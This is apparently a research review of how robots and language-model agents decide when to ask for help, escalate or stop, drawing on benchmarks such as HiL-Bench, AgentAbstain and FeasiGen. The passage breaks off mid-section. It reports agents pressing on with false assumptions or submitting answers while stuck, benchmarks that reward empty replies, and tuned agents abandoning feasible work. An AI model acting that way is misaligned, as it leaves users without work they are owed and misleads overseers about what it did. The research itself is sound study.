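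The guarantee also covers only the choice of plan. KnowNo assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. In the kitchen, the robot had a correct plan in 87 percent of trials but completed only 76 percent of tasks, below the 85 percent target. Asking a person which plan to choose can't prevent failures in carrying it out, such as dropping a bowl.

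### Predicting a failed grasp

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements instead of choosing from a list of plans. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) explains why KnowNo doesn't transfer easily to such a model. The model outputs a long series of small motor commands, and errors often build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts away from a carrot, so there may be no single wrong choice to ask about.

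Karli and colleagues instead measured how uncertain the model was about each piece of a movement and trained a small network to recognise patterns of uncertainty that meant the robot needed help. An expert had labelled every step of the training runs as needing help or not. On familiar tasks, the network caught 78 percent of the steps that needed help, and 80 percent of its requests were justified. For comparison, they used conformal prediction to set a cut-off on average uncertainty, with a guarantee of missing at most 20 percent of the steps needing help. This method caught 82 percent, but only 32 percent of its requests were justified, since such a guarantee is easy to meet by asking too often.

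The type of training label also affected when the network asked for help. Marking each run as a success or a failure is much less work than labelling every step. In real-time tests, a network trained on these run labels first asked for help at about the eighth step of a failing run, while the network trained on step labels first asked between the fifth and sixth. But the network trained on step labels also made about six times as many requests during runs that were going to succeed.

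Other detectors are designed to limit unnecessary alarms. *FailureSpot* (2026), which follows the method of *SAFE* (2025), uses successful runs to set a conformal threshold that changes during a task. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) works without examples of failure. It checks for internal activity unlike that seen in training and for successive movement plans that are inconsistent.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* that SAFE and FailureSpot guarantee a limit on false alarms but not on missed failures. Their detector, VLA-TuG, aims to limit both. It uses the robot model's internal activity to produce a failure score at each step. They trained it only on the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it would learn the warning signs rather than what a failure looks like afterward,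 such as a dropped bowl. The user chooses two rates, α and β. If the calibration data support them, the method finds a threshold at which, with 90 percent confidence, the detector flags at most a share α of successful runs and catches at least a share β of failures in time.

With both rates, the user can work out how far to trust an alarm. If a share π of all runs fail, the share of alarms that are genuine is at least

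πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Suppose a failure detector raises an alarm on at least 60 percent of failed runs and at most 20 percent of successful ones. If the robot fails on 30 percent of its runs, at least 56 percent of alarms are genuine. If it fails on only 5 percent, that minimum drops to 14 percent. As robots improve, then, a larger share of the alarms people answer will be false unless the detectors improve too.

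Podolinsky and colleagues tested these guarantees in 14 simulated experiments, each dividing the tasks or data differently. Depending on the target, the method gave no threshold in four to seven of them because the data couldn't support the requested rates. When it gave one, both limits always held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the target, and the limit on missed failures held in 57 to 90 percent. A standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm limit on unfamiliar tasks in at most 21 percent of the experiments.

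This work addresses some of the objections to KnowNo. It covers the slipping gripper, which KnowNo does not, and it can warn a user before deployment that a target is out of reach. But its guarantees still hold only on average, and formally only for tasks like those in the calibration set. Early detection also remains difficult on real robots. On a measure where random alarms would score at most about 20 percent, VLA-TuG scored 39 percent on unseen simulated skills but only 26 percent on unfamiliar tasks with a real robot.

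There is less evidence about what should happen after the alarm. In one demonstration by Podolinsky and colleagues, the detector paused a robot that was about to miss a toy mushroom, and another program nudged the arm into place. They suggest handing the riskiest failures to a person but did not test this. In their main simulated tasks, the robot chose new movements every 0.4 seconds, so an alarm one step ahead could stop the arm but would give a person almost no time to take over. Short warning times also make remote assistance for robotaxis difficult.

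## Do language-model agents ask at the right moment?

A robot running KnowNo asks for help when a program outside its language model finds that more than one option remains. Coding and office agents usually have no such program, so the model itself has to decide when to ask. Most of the evidence on how well models do this comes from tests, but Anthropic has also published data from real use.

### Measuring a model's own threshold

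DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models against the cost rule, using records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person.

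Most prompts included a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. This figure varied, so the researchers could measure how often each model escalated at each accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. Under the cost rule, each threshold below 100 percent is the best one for a particular ratio between how bad a mistake is and how bad a question is.

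| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio at which it would be the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100 percent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most decisions even with a hint that it would always be right. The prompts stated no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that switches from GPT-5-nano to the larger GPT-5-mini would get far fewer questions with the same instructions. Model size doesn't predict the direction of the change, since the larger of the two Qwen models has the higher threshold.

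The researchers also removed the hint to infer each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy. For example, if a model escalates 30 percent of a group of loan decisions both without a hint and with a hint that gives its accuracy as 85 percent, they infer that its own estimate is about 85 percent. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 pairings of a model with a group of cases. The method is indirect, and it relies on curves of escalation rate against stated accuracy, which didn't fall steadily for several models.

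GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy was 80 percent on average, close to its actual 78 percent, but it was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments. Subtracting a constant bias would therefore not help this model.

### Telling the model what a mistake costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. At that ratio, a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75 percent. They also let the models reason for longer. The scores are the share of decisions that followed the 75 percent rule.

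| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, minimal or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

It is hard to fault the models for their scores when the costs weren't stated, because they had no way to work out the ratio. Qwen3.5-9B's results with stated costs are more worrying. The prompt gave it both numbers it needed, but it barely responded to the costs unless it could reason about them, and even then it got about one decision in five wrong.

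Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) almost eliminated these errors. The examples taught Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. If accuracy is 91 percent, the error rate is 9 percent, so a cost ratio of 4 gives 0.36 and the model should act, while a ratio of 20 gives 1.8 and it should escalate. The trained model was nearly perfect, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training.

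Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84 percent. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up its accuracy, usually choosing a figure between 75 and 85 percent. This does little harm when a mistake costs 50 times as much as a question, because the threshold is then 98 percent and the model escalates anyway. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is close to the made-up figures, and the score dropped to between 48 and 68 percent. So the training taught the model to apply the cost rule, but not to estimate its chance of being right. A company could still use the method if it measured the model's accuracy for each kind of case and put that figure in the prompt.

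### Gaps that appear only during the work

In those experiments, the prompt always raised the question of whether to escalate, but an agent at work has to notice for itself that something is missing. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* at Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers. Annotators planted 1,131 gaps in the benchmark's 300 tasks, of which half are software changes and half are database queries.

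In 42 percent of the gaps, a necessary fact is missing, as when a query asks for "quick pit stops" without a time limit. Another 36 percent are ambiguities, such as a request for countries in the Middle East, and 22 percent are contradictions. The agent can ask a simulated person questions. The person supplies the missing fact if a question targets a gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The agent keeps the task throughout, so these are clarifying questions, although Elfeki and colleagues call the skill "selective escalation".

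Most of the gaps become visible only once the agent inspects its environment. Claude Opus 4.6 found 63 percent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the database and its documentation, but only 11 percent from the written request alone.

Elfeki and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines precision, the share of questions that target a gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking:

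Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 8 percent, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 percent, whereas the ordinary average would be 44 percent. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80 percent.

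Ask-F1 doesn't measure how serious a mistake is. An agent that asked 50 questions and resolved all five gaps would score only 18 percent. Under the cost rule, asking them would still have been right if failing the task were worse than having someone answer 50 questions.

### How four models did

Elfeki and colleagues compared runs in which the model received all the missing facts at the start with runs in which it had to ask for them. Each model had three attempts at every task and passed if at least one succeeded.

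| Tasks | Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| | GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 29% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 53% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 36% |
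| | GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 38% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 42% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 28% |

The GPT models asked too few questions to have much chance of resolving the gaps in their tasks. Each question can resolve at most one gap, and database tasks had four gaps on average, but GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per task. A language model classified the failed runs by cause and attributed most of the GPT models' failures to acting on false beliefs. In one run, GPT-5.4 had read that a column called economic_resilience did not exist in the production database, but used it anyway to represent "stable economic conditions".

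Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, more than any other model, but many were too broad to target a specific piece of missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing problems than at acting on them. It explored at length and often never took the decisive step. Elfeki and colleagues examined failures they class as "alignment" failures, such as pursuing the wrong goal. They report that when Claude had nobody to ask, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway in 45 percent of these failures. When it could ask, the figure was 40 percent. Each figure is based on only 20 failed runs.

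On the software tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but the highest pass rate. A higher Ask-F1 therefore doesn't guarantee more finished work, at least when all the scores are this low.

### Does HiL-Bench exaggerate the problem?

Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if models passed it at most 5 percent of the time without asking, so an agent that never asks will score close to zero by design. They also rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as retrying three times. The drop from around 90 percent to single figures is therefore not an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary work. Many vague requests in real offices have a sensible default, and a user may prefer an agent that adopts it and says so.

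The scoring also requires an agent to resolve every gap to pass a task. An agent with a 62 percent chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in about 15 percent of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 38 percent of the time. Claude's recall on the database tasks was 62 percent, and its pass rate was 38 percent. The match is partly luck, since the same calculation gives GPT-5.4-Pro a pass rate of about 1 percent, when it actually passed 17 percent. But a moderate rate of missed gaps clearly leads to a high rate of failed tasks. A real report with one wrong definition out of four might need only a small correction.

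The simulated person is a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which compares each question with a list of the gaps. In a check against human judgements, it recognised 91 percent of the valid questions, so an agent sometimes asks a good question and is told it is irrelevant. A human colleague would probably respond to a vague question by asking what the agent meant or volunteering something useful. In other ways the simulated person is easier to work with than a real one, because it answers immediately and never tires of questions.

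HiL-Bench also has no tasks in which the agent should ask nothing. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in AgentAbstain by pairing each case where the agent should hold back with one where it should act. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, describes a similar design for questions about Singapore law, with 760 incomplete questions that each have a complete version. Without web search, the 19 models tested asked nothing in about 39 percent of the incomplete cases and asked unnecessary questions in about 28 percent of the complete ones. These results are much less dramatic than HiL-Bench's, but they suggest that models ask both too little and too much.

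### The same tasks with other instructions and newer models

The software around a model can also lower its score on HiL-Bench. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding products, some of which have their own tools for asking the user a question. The agents rarely used these tools, sometimes because the product discouraged or blocked questions after the planning stage.

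Stronger instructions helped Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, far more than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Trinh and colleagues told Codex that it must ask and would fail if it didn't, its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 and its pass rate from 7 to 53 percent. Similar changes raised Claude Code's pass rate from 3 percent to at most 15 percent. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. Codex could therefore already find many of the gaps but had to be told to ask about them. Since every task had gaps, the experiment can't show how many pointless questions the same instruction would cause on tasks without gaps.

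Models released since the summer do much better. As of December 5, 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6 Astra has 65.3 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 has 59.0. The best result in the original paper's longer list of models was 29 percent, by GPT-5.5.

Part of that rise may come from changes in how Scale runs the test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24 percent in the paper and 38.3 percent on the leaderboard, although GPT-5.3-Codex stayed at about 4 percent. Developers may also have trained on the 200 public tasks. Still, a 50-point gain is too large to dismiss, and the best models now pass about as many tasks by asking questions as the spring models passed with full information. Pass rates don't measure how many needless questions the models ask.

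Results vary more in other recent tests. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), which simulates long coding sessions with users who make vague requests, most models asked for input in fewer than 20 percent of turns. Claude Opus 5 and HY4-Preview asked often, which helped them work out what the user wanted and pass more tests. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that models that reason at length write better code from complete requirements but don't reliably ask better questions about ambiguous ones. Reasoning did improve escalation in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, but there the prompt supplied the accuracy and the costs, and reasoning about missing information is probably harder.

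### Training agents to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also used HiL-Bench to train Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also gained points equal to the share of gaps it had found.

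With these numbers, finding a new gap in a task with four gaps is worth 0.3 plus 0.25, and a wasted question loses 0.1. The model therefore gains on average by asking whenever the chance of finding a gap is above about 15 percent, and it still gains overall if it wastes five questions for each useful one. A busy person might want a larger penalty for interruptions.

The researchers trained the model separately on 120 tasks of each kind and tested it on 30 others. The version of *HiL Bench* on Scale's website reports the following results.

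| Test tasks | Measure | Before training | After training on the same kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Ask-F1 | 18% | 46% |
| | Passed | 11% | 24% |
| Software | Ask-F1 | 4% | 21% |
| | Passed | 1% | 7% |

Training on one kind of task also helped with the other. Ask-F1 rose to 30 percent on database tasks after training on software tasks alone, and to 12 percent on software tasks after training on database tasks alone. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve. It may partly have learned that there is always something to ask about, because every training and test task had gaps. But its precision also improved, which is hard to explain by extra questions alone. The 13-point gain in database passes amounts to about four of the 30 test tasks.

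Training can include cases where the agent should not ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting alone made models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to help. Their training method uses two rewards. One depends on whether the query was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a separate model assigns to the correct answer, so a vague question that draws an uninformative reply receives almost no reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the strongest competing method, which used a larger model. The test questions, which covered tables, passages and general knowledge, were much shorter than HiL-Bench's tasks.

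Another approach uses a procedure around the model to decide when to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) selects questions whose answers would change how the finished program behaves, and uses each reply to choose the next question or stop. On ClarifyCodeBench, for all four agents tested, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, it had the best balance of precision and recall among the methods compared.

### When Claude Code stops to ask

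Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude Code asked questions in about 500,000 real sessions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it.

Anthropic also uses "more than twice as often" for that second comparison, between Claude's questions and people's interruptions on the most complex tasks. The phrase appears in its list of main findings, which the investment professionals' body CFA UK reproduces. The software company Cosmic reads Anthropic's chart as showing questions in 16.4 percent of turns on those tasks and interruptions in 7.1 percent. A turn is everything the agent does between one message from the user and the next. Accounts that quote only one of the two comparisons therefore seem to disagree, although both can be true.

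Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping and for interrupting, and listed the most common.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical background | 32% |
| To collect test results or other details for diagnosis | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had stalled or was overdoing it | 17% |
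| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13 percent of the stops happened because a request was vague or incomplete, which is the problem HiL-Bench mostly tests. The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which is a deferral because the user makes the decision.

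Anthropic takes the higher rate on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The rate alone doesn't show whether Claude asks at the right moments. If an agent asks in 16 of 100 turns, all 16 questions may have been necessary, or all 16 may have been needless while the agent went ahead on a wrong guess in 16 other turns. Calculating recall requires a list of the gaps. HiL-Bench has one because annotators planted the gaps, but real sessions don't.

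Complex tasks also give an agent more occasions to ask. If a complex task has three times as many doubtful points per turn as a simple one, an agent that asks twice as often is asking about a smaller share of those points. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each user message set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, so a single turn can contain many doubtful points.

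The interruptions are some evidence that Claude fails to ask questions it could have asked. When users break in to supply missing context, Claude has presumably often carried on without asking for it. But interruptions reveal only the omissions that someone noticed, and users who leave the agent to run alone will rarely interrupt.

Claude Code's frequent questions in real use are compatible with its 3 percent pass rate in the tests by Trinh and colleagues. Anthropic found that in real sessions, people make about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. An agent can regularly consult its user about the overall approach and still guess at a missing time limit halfway through the work.

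## Can agents tell that a task is impossible?

An agent can fill the gaps in HiL-Bench tasks by asking a question. Some tasks are impossible whatever the user replies, so the agent has to recognise that it should stop.

### Four kinds of impossible task

A task may be impossible because a tool is missing, as when the furniture maker's agent needs to phone Harlow and has no phone. The request may rest on a false premise, such as an instruction to pay Harlow's March invoice when Harlow sent none in March. Its requirements may contradict each other, as when the agent must pay an £18,400 invoice in full today and keep today's payments under £15,000. Or an obstacle may appear only midway, for example if the bank's system goes down after the agent has prepared the transfer.

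Agents recognise some obstacles much more easily than others. In AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues gave 17 models two versions of each task, one feasible and one the agent should decline. On average, the models handled both versions correctly in 67 percent of pairs when the obstacle was a missing tool and in 56 percent when a tool failed midway. The average fell to 33 percent for contradictory requirements and 28 percent for conflicting evidence, such as a file dated 2024 that the official register dates 2025.

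The type of obstacle therefore mattered more than when it appeared. An agent can check a list to see that a tool is missing, and a broken tool usually returns an error. Nothing flags a contradiction between two requirements, so the agent has to compare them itself. Models completed 90 percent of the feasible tasks in the contradiction group but declined only 41 percent of the impossible ones.

### Removing the tools that every success used

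Impossible tasks are hard to write in bulk, because an agent may find a solution that the writer overlooked. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeasiGen, a method that automates the work. The researchers started with tasks from four public tests of tool use, each with a fixed list of tools. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the tasks, and the researchers then removed the tools that every successful run had used.

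Suppose one agent books a trip using flight search, a calendar and a payment tool, while another uses flight search, a map and the payment tool. FeasiGen removes flight search and payment, and leaves the calendar and the map.

The method produced 1,036 tasks meant to be infeasible from 2,327 originals. Two people checked a sample of 283 and agreed, after discussing their differences, that 268 (94.7 percent) were infeasible. In eight of the other 15, a remaining tool could do the job of the one removed. For example, one task no longer had a dictionary but still had a wiki and a search engine.

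Cheng and colleagues then told nine models to check before starting whether the available tools were sufficient and, if not, to reply "STOP" and name what was missing. The false continue rate, the share of infeasible tasks on which a model didn't stop, ranged from 23.5 percent for GPT-5.5 to 73.9 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. An agent whose instructions never mention infeasibility would probably do worse. Carrying on used between 2.3 and 5 times as much text as stopping early.

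The rates were highest on tasks from tau-bench, which simulates multi-turn customer service conversations for a shop and an airline. Five of the nine models continued on more than 85 percent of these tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 99.1 percent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that long chains of dependent steps make a missing tool harder to notice.

The FeasiGen paper reports keeping only tasks that all the models had completed. That rule seems to allow at most about 27 tau-bench tasks, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed only 16.4 percent of the 165, but FeasiGen's set has 107. The tasks are probably still sound, since human checkers confirmed 28 of the 30 they sampled.

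### Does a planner stop too often?

Cheng and colleagues also split the work between two models. A planner breaks the task into steps and identifies the capabilities it needs, and an executor calls the tools. They report that this reduced the false continue rate from 54.6 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro working alone to 17.5 percent when it carried out plans by GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 working alone continued on only 23.5 percent of infeasible tasks, so most of the improvement could come from leaving the decision to the model that is better at recognizing them.

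Other pairs give stronger evidence that planning itself changes the decision.

| Model | False continue rate alone | False continue rate as planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

The two models that were worst at stopping on their own had the lowest false continue rates as planners. Perhaps writing a plan made them name each tool they needed and notice which were missing. They may also have become too ready to give up, which would lower the rate as well, since a planner that declares every task impossible has a false continue rate of zero. Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so nobody knows how many feasible ones the planners would have stopped. The paper gives the pairs a combined score for both kinds of task, but for feasible tasks it uses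 the executor's success rate when working alone, which assumes the planner never stops a feasible task.

### How an agent that does nothing can score well

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in tau-bench itself. The benchmark's designers deliberately made 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks impossible. In one kind of task, a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, but the scoring program checks only that the database is unchanged at the end.

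An agent that returns empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than the 35 percent reported for an agent built on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues found the same flaw in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites. When the correct answer was "N/A", the language model grader accepted an empty reply.

AgentAbstain removes this reward by pairing a feasible and an impossible version of each task and giving credit only when the agent is right on both. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. An agent that ignores the task and acts at random with probability p is right on both versions with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25 percent. Silent halts, which AgentAbstain counts as failures, made up 17.8 percent of the runs on impossible tasks.

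Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired score, 59.5 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4 percent. Gemini completed more of the feasible tasks (90.5 percent to Claude's 76.5), but Claude declined more of the impossible ones (79.0 percent to Gemini's 65.4). By the cost rule, Claude is the better choice if wrong actions do serious harm and impossible requests are common, and Gemini is better if most requests are feasible and mistakes do little harm. Both models are older than the current leaders on HiL-Bench, so newer models may well score higher.

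### Does reasoning help?

Cheng and colleagues found that letting a model reason at length before acting usually helped it stop. Reasoning lowered the false continue rate from 75.7 to 61.1 percent for one mid-sized Qwen3.5 model and from 72.4 to 57.8 percent for another, but raised it from 40.0 to 44.7 percent for the largest. With reasoning on, the largest model tended to suggest outside services the user could try when it should have stopped.

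An earlier study, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), found that reasoning made models worse at declining unanswerable questions. It tested 20 models on a collection that includes more than 35,000 such questions, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. It also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. The reasoning models were better at answering maths and science questions, but they declined unanswerable ones 24 percent less often on average, and they often invented the missing fact.

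The two studies mostly measure different things. FeasiGen removes a tool from an agent and tells it to check for missing tools. AbstentionBench asks for a single answer without tools, and its main tests don't include that kind of instruction. When Kirichenko and colleagues added an instruction to abstain where appropriate, both kinds of model abstained more often. FeasiGen also compares models with reasoning on and off, while the 24 percent figure measures the effect of further training.

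Neither the warning nor the training fully explains the difference, though. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) warned models that information might be missing. Reasoning models still did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while their non-reasoning counterparts did better on the unanswerable ones. In AbstentionBench, giving one reasoning model more time to reason made it more accurate but no more likely to abstain, and sometimes less likely.

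A more likely explanation is that the two kinds of task are missing different things. When a tool is missing, a model that reasons can check its plan against the list of available tools. There is no such list for a maths problem with a missing number, and a model trained on problems that always have an answer may learn to give one anyway. This is a guess, because neither study ran the same models on both kinds of task.

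Reasoning models often identify that a question is missing information. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models did so within about the first quarter of their reasoning. The models then kept reasoning, and tended to write more about unanswerable questions than answerable ones, while the 83 people in a comparison study took about the same time on both. *AbstentionBench* also reports models expressing doubt in their reasoning and then giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to act on the distinction.

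Training can reduce this failure. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded correct outcomes and penalised any reasoning after the model had determined whether information was missing. Abstention improved by an average of 14.7 percent, and the reasoning became 44 percent shorter. Teaching a model to decline need not make it worse at hard problems. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), training on questions with missing premises slightly raised the share of hard maths problems that two models solved within eight attempts.

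### Knowing, acting and holding

In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measure whether an agent recognises that a task is impossible separately from how it responds. They distinguish knowing (correctly judging whether a task is feasible), acting (proceeding or stopping accordingly) and holding (keeping a sound judgement when challenged, but being willing to correct a bad one).

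They made 96 blocked tasks for an agent that works through a computer's command line and 96 for a retail service agent, and kept the feasible originals for comparison. The blocked tasks are of three types:

- **Infeasible:** something the task needs does not exist. One request is to recover eleven records when there were only ever five.
- **Ambiguous:** the requirements conflict or are incomplete. A customer wants to modify an item but keep the order cancellable, which the shop's system does not allow.
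- **Trap:** the obstacle appears only during the work. The agent looks up an order and finds that it belongs to a different customer.

In a baseline test on 64 of the command-line tasks, an agent built on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 but handled only 26 correctly. To pass, it also had to avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the right reason. The gap can therefore include tasks where the agent stopped without the required notice, as well as those where it identified the obstacle but carried on.

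Chen and colleagues also checked who wrote the notice. In one test, they let the software around the model inspect the computer's files and write the notice. A scorer that checked only for a valid notice would have passed 53 of 64 tasks, although the agent had written none of the notices.

They then used an automatic search to improve the prompts and control software without changing the model. When the search rewarded only correct stops, the success rate on blocked command-line tasks rose from 45.3 to 93.8 percent, but the search had used these same tasks to choose the best version. After a similar search, the retail agent still handled 8 of 32 new blocked tasks correctly, and its completions of new feasible tasks fell from 19 to 9 of 32. None of the failures on feasible tasks was an explicit refusal, so a count of needless refusals would miss them. A version chosen for both stopping correctly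 and completing work handled 10 of 32 blocked tasks and completed 19 of 32 feasible ones. With one run per task, the gain from 8 to 10 could easily be chance.

No version of the retail agent handled any of the 11 new traps correctly. These traps produce no error message, so the agent has to notice that two records conflict. The traps therefore resemble the conflicting evidence that was hardest for agents in AgentAbstain, and the result doesn't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that the timing of an obstacle matters little.

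Agents that were better at stating whether a task was feasible did not always do better work. Chen and colleagues separately asked the retail agents how likely each task was to be feasible. Given one feasible and one blocked task at random, the original agent would rate the feasible one higher about 63 percent of the time. This rose to 86 percent for the version chosen only for stopping and 83 percent for the version chosen for both goals. These two versions told the tasks apart about equally well, but one completed 9 feasible tasks and the other 19.

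To test whether agents hold to their judgements, the researchers asked the agents chosen for both goals once, in neutral terms, to reconsider. In retail, this corrected 57.9 percent of wrong judgements and overturned 2.5 percent of right ones, although the agent also gave up in 12 of 347 runs on feasible tasks that it had first judged correctly. The command-line agent did not improve. After the request, it failed the full standard in 13.1 percent of the runs in which it had already abandoned a blocked task, and it passed in none of the runs in which it had not stopped. The standard was stricter after the request, which may account for some of those failures.

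## Why do agents carry on when they have reason to stop?

The command-line agent in *Agentic Self-Awareness* often identified an obstacle and still handled the task wrongly. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how long coding agents keep working after they have seen an obstacle. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes software bugs that agents can often fix and breaks the environment the agent works in, for example by making the source code read-only.

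### Twelve ways to block a solvable task

The researchers chose 102 bugs from ten Python projects. The agent can run commands, edit files and submit its work. It can also mark its submission as unverified and explain why, which gives it an honest way to end a run it can't finish. It has a limit of 80 steps, which was enough for 98.5 percent of runs with no fault or only a temporary one. The twelve faults fall into four groups.

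| Group | Faults | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barriers | Read-only file system; no space to write; unreadable source code; source code the agent may not edit; missing software library; workspace lost early on | Check whether it can recover, then report what outside help it needs |
| Limits on testing | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; workspace lost after an edit | Save the repair and report that it is untested |
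| Temporary faults | A version-control command fails once; the workspace fails twice | Try again and continue |
| Task mismatch | The reported bug is already absent | Check, then report that there is nothing to fix |

For every fault except the temporary ones, the researchers wrote down what an agent must have observed before it has sufficient evidence. After a refused edit, the agent must also have seen that another user owns the file, or have tried and failed to change its permissions. For a lost workspace, it must have received three connection errors in a row, because the temporary version of that fault clears after two. A program then marks the first step at which a run meets the standard. By that step, the agent's own results point to the fault, but they don't prove that every possible repair would fail.

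### Forty more tool calls

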